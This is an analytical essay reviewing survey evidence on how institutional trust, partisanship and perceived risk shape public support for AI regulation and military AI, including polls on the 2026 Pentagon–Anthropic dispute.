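Bullock and colleagues ran this version as a robustness check and found an effect of 0.09 for both slowing AI and bans. More than half of the original effect therefore came from the questions about power. This counts against the claim that trust matters, but it supports the second path, which concerns belief that rules will work. A person who thinks governments cannot enforce rules on AI has little reason to ask for them, even if she thinks officials are honest.

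If trust affects support and the model is right, the regression coefficient of 0.09 estimates how support for slowing AI would change if people came to trust the government more while their opinions of companies and AI stayed the same. The simple correlation of −0.28 does not hold those opinions fixed. It is negative because Americans in this survey who distrusted the government usually distrusted companies and AI as well, and so were on average more supportive of slowing AI than those who trusted it. A campaign looking for supporters would need the correlation, because people who differ in their trust of the government also tend to differ in these other opinions.

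The same method can test whether distrust of the government makes AI seem more dangerous. Trust in the government has a correlation of −0.31 with perceived risk, so people who distrust the government tend to see more danger. But when the equations include trust in companies and in AI, the coefficient for trust in the government is about 0.01. In this survey, people seem to have judged the danger by what they thought of companies and of AI itself, with their opinion of the government adding nothing.

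### A larger survey in which trust hardly mattered

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found almost no link between institutional trust and support for regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, and said how much confidence they had in their government and in technology companies. Average agreement was 5.3.

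After controlling for country, demographics, ideology, knowledge of AI and perceived risk, people with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher on support than those with low confidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. People with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher, the opposite of what the AIMS survey suggests. That difference was not significant at the 5% level in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers only distinguished people who agreed from those who did not. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity.

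The survey also included a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation. The proposals also differed in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Government authority and international rules each added about 3 points. Respondents who saw AI as a risk had a stronger preference for safety, while trust mainly affected who respondents thought should regulate.

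| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Effect of a safety purpose instead of innovation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 (not significant) |

People can evidently want AI regulated without wanting safety regulation in particular. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but they were almost as happy with rules that promote innovation as with rules that protect people.

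### Why the two surveys disagree

The disagreement about government trust is smaller than it appears. Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in AI technologies, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not. Leaving that variable out of the equations for the AIMS survey and using the single trust question lowers the government coefficient from 0.11 to zero. Adding perceived risk, which Lundgren and Tallberg did include, raises it only to 0.04. In both surveys, therefore, general trust in government, as opposed to faith in its power, is only weakly related to support for regulation once trust in companies is taken into account.

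The disagreement about companies is real. Trust in AI companies has a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI in the American survey, while confidence in technology companies has one of 0.04 with support for regulation in the international survey. The first step of the path from distrust to regulation looks almost identical in both. The correlation between trust in companies and perceived risk is −0.39 in one and −0.37 in the other. The surveys differ in the second step, because perceived risk has a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI but only 0.11 with agreement that AI requires regulation. If distrust of companies worked only through perceived risk, one would expect these correlations between trust in companies and support:

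−0.39 × 0.60 = −0.23 (slowing AI)

−0.37 × 0.11 = −0.04 (regulation in general)

In the international survey, the path would be very hard to detect even if it worked exactly as the theory implies. The figure of 0.11 somewhat understates the importance of perceived risk, because support was lowest among respondents who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity. People who are enthusiastic about AI may also want rules, perhaps because they expect rules to make it more useful.

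The difference is most likely due to the surveys asking people to support different things. Someone who trusts AI companies can agree that AI "requires regulation" while imagining light rules that the companies would accept, but would find it harder to support a ban on their most advanced products. Distrust of companies should therefore matter more for proposals that would restrict them more.

A German survey supports this explanation, although it did not measure institutional trust. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews conducted with 1,506 people in June 2023. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow joins two answers if one helps to predict the other directly, rather than only through a third answer. The network also gives the probability of each answer given a person's answers to other questions.

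About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Their opinion of the EU's planned AI rules accounted for 33% of the variation in this answer, voting intention for 13%, and having recently seen something about AI in the media for 12%. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounted for only 0.4%, but it accounted for 88% of the variation in whether people thought the EU rules were strict enough. Among those who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% said the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

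In the network, fear of losing control affects support for legal requirements only through opinions of the EU rules. Combining the published probabilities along that route gives support of about 88% among people who strongly reject this fear and 91% among those who strongly share it. The fear therefore hardly changes whether Germans want any law, because nearly all of them do, but it nearly triples the share who want stricter rules. If distrust works partly through perceived danger, it should also have little effect on support for having a law and a larger effect on support for stricter rules.

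Only 23% of respondents in the German survey had heard of the EU rules before the interview, so many probably formed an opinion on the spot. When they called the rules too weak, they may have been expressing fear of AI. Cremaschi and colleagues also ruled out some arrows in their diagram in advance, such as one from attitudes to AI to voting intention, so the arrows do not establish what causes what.

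Differences in how the surveys measured trust may matter too. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in government and technology companies generally, while the AIMS questions concerned their role in AI, and people can trust an institution in general without trusting it with AI. Careless answers could also have weakened the links between trust and support in the international survey, since about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. But perceived risk predicted support in the same sample, so carelessness cannot fully explain the weak links.

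The importance of date and country is harder to judge. More than two years passed between the surveys, and AI companies became much more prominent in that time. Lundgren and Tallberg's regression also gives one average effect of trust for all seven countries, which could be close to zero even if trust in government increased support for regulation in one country and reduced it in another.

A single survey could settle much of this by asking the same people whether AI requires regulation, whether governments should slow its development, and whether governments should ban the most advanced systems. If question wording explains the disagreement, distrust of companies should be almost unrelated to answers to the first question and clearly related to answers to the other two. Asking separately whether people think the government is honest and whether it can enforce rules would also show which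 doubt makes them give up on regulation.

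## Trust in the military and views on military AI

Americans trust the military more than the rest of the government. In June 2026, 61% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026). Of the 17 institutions in the survey, only small business ranked higher. Large technology companies were at 20%, their lowest figure since Gallup first included them in 2020.

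The military is also the institution most likely to use AI to kill people. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. This is surprising if trust in an institution makes its technology seem safer, because most Americans trust the military. Together, the two polls imply that at least 12% of adults have confidence in the military but don't want it to select targets with AI.

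### Whom Americans trusted with AI in 2018

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. They asked how much confidence people had in different organisations to develop and manage AI in the public's best interests. University researchers came first, with 50% of respondents saying they had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, and the US military came second, with 49%. Scientific organisations, technology companies other than Facebook, and intelligence agencies came next. The federal and state governments and the United Nations ranked lower, and Facebook was last.

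The one-point gap between the top two organisations could easily be due to chance. According to *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, each respondent rated only five of 15 organisations on developing AI, so about 670 people rated each one. The military's ranking above the civilian government that commands it is more surprising.

Even so, people trusted the military less with AI than they did in general. Another survey from around that time found that 83% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests. So about a third of adults seem to have trusted the military in general but to have had less confidence in its handling of AI. Some of them may not have known how it would use the technology.

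### AI researchers' distrust of the military

AI researchers trust the military much less than the public does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. In September and October 2019, respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). Those working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public in 2018. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with averages of 1.74 and 1.06.

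The two groups answered slightly different questions, and only 17% of the invited researchers took part. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 0.83 on a scale that spans three points. Researchers also had more trust in the government of the country where they worked than in its military, whereas the American public trusted the military more.

The researchers surveyed objected mainly to particular uses. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey of American AI professionals by Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), who found more opposition to battlefield uses than to others.

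Researchers can act on their distrust by refusing to work on military AI. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse images with AI, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Among the researchers surveyed a year later, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign. It is easier to say this in a survey than to do it, so the share who would resign is probably smaller.

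### Whether the public's ranking still holds

The military may have lost its lead over technology companies in public trust on AI. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), reports a survey of 1,976 adults that the polling company Morning Consult conducted on 25 February 2026. On AI decisions, 22% most trusted an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, and 25% were not sure whom to trust.

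The 14% is not comparable with the 49% from 2018, because people in the newer poll seem to have chosen only one institution. Someone who trusts the military but trusts the board more would count only towards the board's total. The order is more informative. Scientists still rank first, but the military is now level with AI companies rather than ahead of them. Morning Consult conducted the newer poll while the Pentagon was threatening an AI company, which may have temporarily reduced trust in the military.

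Trust in the government to use AI for surveillance is lower still. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), another Morning Consult poll, surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. Of these, 27% had at least a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it, and 35% had none. The question did not mention the military, so it can't show whether people trust soldiers more than civilian officials with the same tools.

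### What predicts support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people about military AI. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States between late January and early March 2026. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most flattering results afterwards.

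Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the human role decreased from one use to the next. The table shows the average ratings in three of the countries.

| Military use of AI | United Kingdom | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
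| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.14 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.65 |

The system that destroys enemy units on its own was rated lowest in all nine countries, but its rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. The same people were much stricter when asked about the principle. On average, Germans rated their agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control at 6.17 out of 7, yet they gave a system that makes such decisions 4.15. The survey described the system as a defence system, which may have made it more acceptable. Polls that ask only about the principle may therefore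 exaggerate opposition to actual weapons.

To explain the differences between people, the researchers averaged each person's six ratings and ran a regression controlling for age, gender, education and country. The coefficients below show how many points support changes on the seven-point scale for each one-point increase in a predictor.

| Predictor | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | 0.45 |
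| Willingness to use military force (hawkishness) | 0.17 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | 0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.10 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Trust in major powers | −0.02 |

People seem to judge military AI largely by what they think of AI in general. Moral opposition to machines that kill was unrelated to overall support for the six uses, although it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous weapon.

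People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Two of the four risk statements were that people risk losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions, and that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who find AI dangerous may want their own country to have it because its enemies will, or that some people see AI as powerful for both good and harm. The result could also come from a habit of choosing high numbers, which would help explain why confidence in the international order predicted more support too, when the researchers had expected less. A similar habit may explain egalitarians' support for autonomous weapons in 2021.

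Missing answers are another reason for caution. Only 666 of the 1,000 respondents in Britain rated all six uses, and in France 567 did. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates, so the results partly rest on guesses about people who said they couldn't judge.

### Distrust of one's own state and of foreign states

The survey's trust questions covered whether China, Russia and the United States behave responsibly in the world, but not how much people trusted their own armed forces. For Americans, trust in the United States is the closest available measure of trust in their own state, and it predicted slightly more support for military AI. The coefficient was 0.06, so Americans with complete trust in their country would be only 0.36 points more supportive than those with none. Across all nine countries, the corresponding difference for belief in AI's benefits is 2.7 points.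 In China, trust in China had no clear link with support.

Distrust of a foreign state can have the opposite effect. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. These links were also small, but they show why "distrust of governments" is too broad a category here, because a Finn who distrusts Russia has a reason to want better weapons, while one who distrusts the Finnish government has a reason to worry about them.

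Americans also become more willing to build AI weapons when a rival might do so first. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* describes a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit. The poll surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. At first, 48% opposed American development of autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of adults switched to supporting the weapons.

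The second question gives people a reason to build the weapons and no reason not to, so some increase was likely. A fairer test would give a random half of the sample an opposing reason, such as the chance of accidents. In a similar experiment by Zhang and Dafoe in 2018, people who read about the risks of an arms race between the United States and China became slightly less supportive of investing in military AI. A nationalist message and a message about AI's threat to humanity had no effect.

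The change in the Gallup and SCSP poll suggests that many opponents were not mainly afraid of losing control of the weapons. If nobody can control an AI weapon, the world becomes more dangerous when a rival builds one, and more dangerous still when another is built in response. An opponent who only distrusts her own army might reasonably change her mind, because she may trust the foreign army even less. But some people may believe the weapons are uncontrollable and still fear defeat more.

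Support for building such weapons also doesn't imply support for using them. In ITIF's poll, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI weapons to understand and defend against them, even if it never deploys them. Only 21% supported developing and deploying them.

### Reliability, trust and blame

People may object to a machine that kills because they think it will make mistakes, or because nobody will be held responsible for the deaths. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, investigated both concerns with three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much a human or a machine controlled a military system, and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed a drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

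Giving the machine more autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought it was, but it reduced interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. It also reduced how much they blamed the operator. Autonomy seems to have left judgements of competence almost unchanged but weakened something closer to trust in goodwill.

Trust in the weapons' reliability did not fall as the human role shrank, which suggests that Americans do not oppose autonomous weapons chiefly because they expect malfunctions. Blame did fall, which fits a worry about accountability. A court can try a soldier who kills civilians, but it is less clear whom to punish when software chose the target. Zwald and colleagues did not test whether people who already distrust the military react more strongly.

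Information about mistakes can still change opinions of autonomous weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and two colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects on support for the weapons in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People may therefore not consider autonomous weapons especially unreliable until someone tells them how the weapons could fail.

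### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute gave Americans a choice between siding with an AI company and siding with the military. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a deadline to grant the military broader access or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

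According to Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models to be available for "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. The practical argument is that an army can't depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with an essential operation. The democratic argument is that voters can remove a government but not the managers of a private company. One voter in Change Research's survey compared Anthropic to a fork maker who forbids customers to use their right hand.

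Anthropic argues that its rules prevent misuse. Almost forty employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI supported the company in a court brief, arguing that AI surveillance endangers American democracy and that current systems are too immature for lethal autonomous weapons. A supplier may also know its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. A promise to obey the law does little to reassure someone who thinks the law allows too much surveillance.

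Courts have also disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, in a separate and narrower case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

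Someone who distrusts both the company and the Pentagon has no obvious side to take. If the company wins, it restrains the military but may later change its own rules for commercial reasons. If the Pentagon wins, only the law limits the military, and only as far as the government is willing to follow it.

### What the polls on the dispute measured

Four polls within about two weeks asked who should prevail. YouGov (2026) conducted one of them for *The Economist*. The last two columns give the share of each party that sided with the company.

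| Poll | Date and sample | Company's side | Military's or government's side | Undecided or other | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | 53% | 29% | 18% | 58% | 43% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | 41% (negotiate limits) | 28% (force or ban the company) | 31% | Not reported | Not reported |
| YouGov | 6–9 March, US adults | 44% | 25% | 31% | 64% | 24% |
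| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | 47% | 31% | 21% | 78% | 14% |

The company's side led in every poll, but the questions differed in important ways. ITIF asked whether companies should be allowed to restrict their technology, "including banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons". Those uses are unpopular, so mentioning them probably increased support for the companies. The alternative was to give the military full access "to ensure national security", a phrase that favours the other side.

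Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which paid for the second poll, is an advocacy group with a position on the dispute. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that ARI's president and vice president of policy signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. The poll asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The options were to negotiate limits, to require the company to allow these uses, or to ban it from doing business in the country. There was no option to accept the refusal or buy from another company. The 41% who chose negotiation may therefore include people who favour the Pentagon but dislike coercion.

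In a survey by Change Research, which names no outside sponsor, answers depended heavily on whether people could choose a compromise. In a general question about companies and the military, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless, and 23% wanted the two to work out a compromise. A second question described the dispute and asked whether people sided with Anthropic or Hegseth. Support for the company's side was 5 points higher, at 47%, and support for the military's side was 14 points higher, at 31%. Many people who preferred a compromise probably chose Hegseth when it wasn't an option.

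The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 15 points in ITIF's poll, 40 in YouGov's and 64 in Change Research's. Opinion may have become more partisan as the dispute got more attention, since 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about it. Registered voters may also be more partisan than other adults. But Change Research named Hegseth, a member of a Republican administration, and many people probably answered based on their opinion of him. Trust in the armed forces seems to have mattered less, because voters from military families preferred Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

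The dispute is therefore a poor test of what people do when they distrust both institutions. None of these polls reports whether the same people distrusted both AI companies and the military, and a Democrat could side with Anthropic because she distrusts the administration, whatever she thinks of the company. The high share of undecided answers is a better clue, and suggests that many people know which limits they want but not who should set them. In ARI's poll, 31% did not know what the government should do about a company that refuses, but only 15% were unsure whether a human should have to approve lethal force.

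### What people who distrust the military fear

The difference between the parties offers a rough way to tell whether distrust of the military goes with fear of losing control of AI or with fear of what the army would do with it, such as surveillance and killing. In Gallup's June 2026 survey, the share with confidence in the military was 46 percentage points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. If party were related to another opinion only through this trust, then

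party gap in the opinion = 0.46 × difference between trusting and distrusting people

ITIF's poll found that 77% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight. This 4-point gap implies a difference of only about 9 points between people who distrust the military and people who trust it. In the same poll, 81% of each party agreed that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force.

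The results are very different for particular uses. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 56% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats supported the military using AI to select targets. For surveillance "for security purposes", the figures were 61% and 30%. By the same formula, trust alone could explain these gaps only if trusting people were 78 points more supportive of AI targeting than distrusting people, and 67 points more supportive of surveillance. Those differences are implausibly large, so party must matter in other ways too, for instance because Republicans are more hawkish or trust the president who commands the military.

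The contrast still suggests that distrust of the military is more closely related to opposition to surveillance and killing than to doubts about AI's reliability. But something other than trust could make Republicans doubt AI's reliability, which would hide the influence of trust. Castelo and Ward found that conservatives are more averse to AI in high-stakes tasks, so this is possible.

Questions about concern separate fear of errors from fear of surveillance less clearly. In ITIF's poll, 61% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans were very concerned about AI making errors in high-stakes military situations "with no human to intervene". For mass surveillance of Americans by the government, the figures were 59% and 48%, a gap of 11 points compared with 10. Distrust of the military may therefore add to both fears. But people who worry about such errors may doubt the military's judgement in removing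 the human, rather than fear a weapon that won't stop when ordered to.

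## How distrust shifts with the party in power and between countries

An election can change whom a survey question about "the government" refers to, but studies of attitudes to AI usually treat trust in the government as a lasting trait. In 2024, US Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats about the government's ability to regulate AI, but by 2026 Democrats were more doubtful.

### Before and after a change of government

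*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults with one from 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The table shows the share of people who had little or no confidence in each institution, with independents grouped with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
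|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Doubts about the government rose by only 5 points among all adults, but they rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 points among Republicans.

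The figures allow a rough estimate of how much distrust depends on who governs. Suppose Democrats and Republicans have usual levels of doubt *d* and *r*, doubt changed by the same amount *t* in both parties between the two years, and being out of power adds *o*. Then:

Democrats in 2024: *d* = 54

Republicans in 2024: *r* + *o* = 70

Democrats in 2026: *d* + *t* + *o* = 74

Republicans in 2026: *r* + *t* = 61

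The solution is *o* = 14.5, *t* = 5.5 and *r* = 55.5. Being out of power adds about 14.5 points of doubt, while the underlying difference between the parties is only 1.5 points. This assumes that both parties react equally strongly to losing power, which can't be tested with only four figures. For companies, the same calculation shows that being out of power adds 6.5 points, so distrust of AI companies also seems to depend on which party governs, though less strongly.

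However, most distrust does not depend on the party in power. Even with their own party in the White House, 54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. These percentages can also change without anyone changing their mind. If some Republicans who dislike President Trump stopped calling themselves Republicans, the remaining Republicans would look more trusting. Some people may also use the question to express what they think of the president, so a Democrat's answer may have changed more than her view of how well officials would inspect an AI laboratory.

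The reversal happened within about two months of Trump taking office. In another survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The interviews took place from 24 to 30 March 2025, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. The new administration had little record on AI to judge, so many people were probably reacting to who was in charge. The question was worded differently from those in the table, so only the direction of the gap is comparable.

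Democrats had not lost trust in governments generally. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with only about a third of Republicans. At least 18% of Democrats therefore trusted the EU but not their own country.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that in most of 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI effectively. Taken alone, this could mean that people vote for parties they already trust. The American reversal is better evidence that holding power affects trust, because the two parties' supporters swapped positions when the presidency passed from one party to the other.

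### Why trust in government is not a fixed predictor

If people distrust the government more when the other party is in power, the correlation between distrust and support for regulation can change sign when power changes hands, even if distrust has no effect on that support. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans want more regulation, as in Annenberg's survey from early 2026. Suppose also that within each party, people who distrust the government are as likely to want more regulation as everyone else.

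With Pew's 2024 figures, Democrats make up 54 / (54 + 70) = 44% of the doubters, so support among doubters is

0.44 × 77% + 0.56 × 53% = 63.5%

Support for regulation is higher among people who are not doubters, at 67.5%, because more of them are Democrats. With the 2026 figures, Democrats make up 55% of the doubters, and support is 66% among doubters and 63% among the rest. A researcher would conclude that distrust reduced support for regulation under Biden and increased it under Trump, although it had no effect in either year.

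Controlling for party removes this error. Bullock and colleagues controlled for political orientation, a close substitute, when they found that trust in government predicted support for slowing AI (0.23). But their data come from 2023, and the relationship may depend on the government's policies. People who trust an administration that favours strict rules may expect those rules to work, while people who trust one that opposes them may decide they are unnecessary. The coefficient could therefore be smaller, or even negative, under a different government.

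Researchers could study how distrust shifts with the party in power by interviewing the same people before and after a change of government. They could also ask separately about an agency's current leaders and its permanent staff, since an election mainly replaces the leaders.

### When the parties diverged over AI

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports a daily survey that shows when the parties began to differ about AI itself. Starting on 18 April 2024, an automated system recruited 11 Americans a day from the online panel Prolific. They rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, scored from −3 to +3. By 31 May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

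Average support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025 and then fell by about 0.98 points a year. It was still slightly positive in the last 30 days, at 0.46. From December 2024, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

An election is a natural test of the trust shortcut. The timing here is consistent with it, since Republicans could by then expect their party to be in charge. Jones hypothesizes that people's support for powerful technologies depends on how much power their party has in the federal government.

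The evidence is only suggestive. Jones interviewed about 330 people a month, and splitting them by party leaves too few to be sure which month the lines crossed. The survey also measured support for developing AI rather than fear of it, and did not ask about trust in the government. Jones mentions two other possible causes. AI may have appealed more to Republicans as it became more commercial, and Democrats may have disliked Elon Musk's growing association with it. The Musk explanation is also partly about trust, because it concerns who controls AI.

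The survey did ask about generalised trust, and average support was 1.11 among people who said most people can be trusted and 0.89 among those who said you can't be too careful. Jones had expected wary people to be less supportive because they would imagine more sinister uses of AI. They were, but the difference of 0.22 is small. It is about the same as the difference for one step on an 11-point scale of willingness to take risks (0.20), and a third of the gap between men and women (0.67). A question with only two answers may understate the influence of generalised trust, but low generalised trust does not seem to be a major source of opposition to AI.

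### Whether AI already divides the parties

Two other surveys seem to disagree about how partisan AI has become. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed about 6,000 American and Canadian adults on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They then used latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers.

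The analysis produced four groups. People who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers wanted policies that delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation of businesses or bans on some automated systems. More optimistic people preferred retraining and help for workers moving to new industries. These beliefs aligned with people's existing party preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit the division.

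By contrast, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a relatively nonpartisan issue. In their University of Wisconsin survey from October 2025, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. The difference by age was much larger, at 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 and 44.1% of those aged 65 and over.

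Both findings can be right because they concern different opinions. Two people can agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether the government should ban anything. The warning from Borwein and colleagues is also about economic effects, and people could split by party over jobs but not over whether anyone can control AI.

Even the direction of the party gap depends on the question. In the Wisconsin survey, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of federal funding for AI research (54% against 45%) and slightly more supportive of industry funding (57% against 53%). In Jones's survey from the same period, which asked about "further development," Republicans were more supportive. People may associate "research" with universities and "further development" with technology companies. The samples also differ, since Jones used a panel of online workers that did not fully represent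 the population.

Democrats and Republicans may also have diverged since October 2025. By September 2026, an AP-NORC poll found Democrats 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast. Only repeating the Wisconsin question could show whether they now differ about the risk too.

### Trust in governments around the world

Americans had less trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly than people in any other country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI. Trust was 31% in the United States and 81% in Singapore, with an average of 54%. The figures come from Ipsos (2025), which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025.

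The comparison has other limits. Ipsos did not survey China. It interviewed only about 500 people in Singapore, who were more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population. The average also gives Singapore as much weight as India.

Americans may not be the least trusting, either. Pew's survey from the same weeks found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues report a median of 55% across 25 countries, with the lowest figure in Greece (22%), which Ipsos did not cover. Pew asked about trust in the country to regulate AI "effectively", while Ipsos asked about the government and used the word "responsibly". People may find it easier to say that they trust their country than their government.

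The communications company Edelman measures general trust in 28 countries (Edelman, 2026). Its index is the average share of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. The table compares this index with Ipsos's results for six countries.

| Country | Trust the government to regulate AI | Do not trust it | AI makes them nervous | AI makes them excited | Edelman's general trust index |
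|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 14% | 58% | 67% | 64 |
| Indonesia | 76% | 18% | 43% | 80% | 73 |
| Germany | 49% | 42% | 46% | 45% | 44 |
| Hungary | 33% | 59% | 55% | 44% | Not covered |
| Japan | 32% | 51% | 29% | 46% | 38 |
| United States | 31% | 58% | 64% | 38% | 47 |
| Average of all countries surveyed | 54% | 37% | 53% | 52% | 57 |

General distrust does not fully explain the American result. Germans score lower than Americans on Edelman's trust index but trust their government much more on AI. Trust in government on AI is almost equally low in Japan and the United States, but more Japanese expressed neither trust nor distrust, so fewer of them distrust their government.

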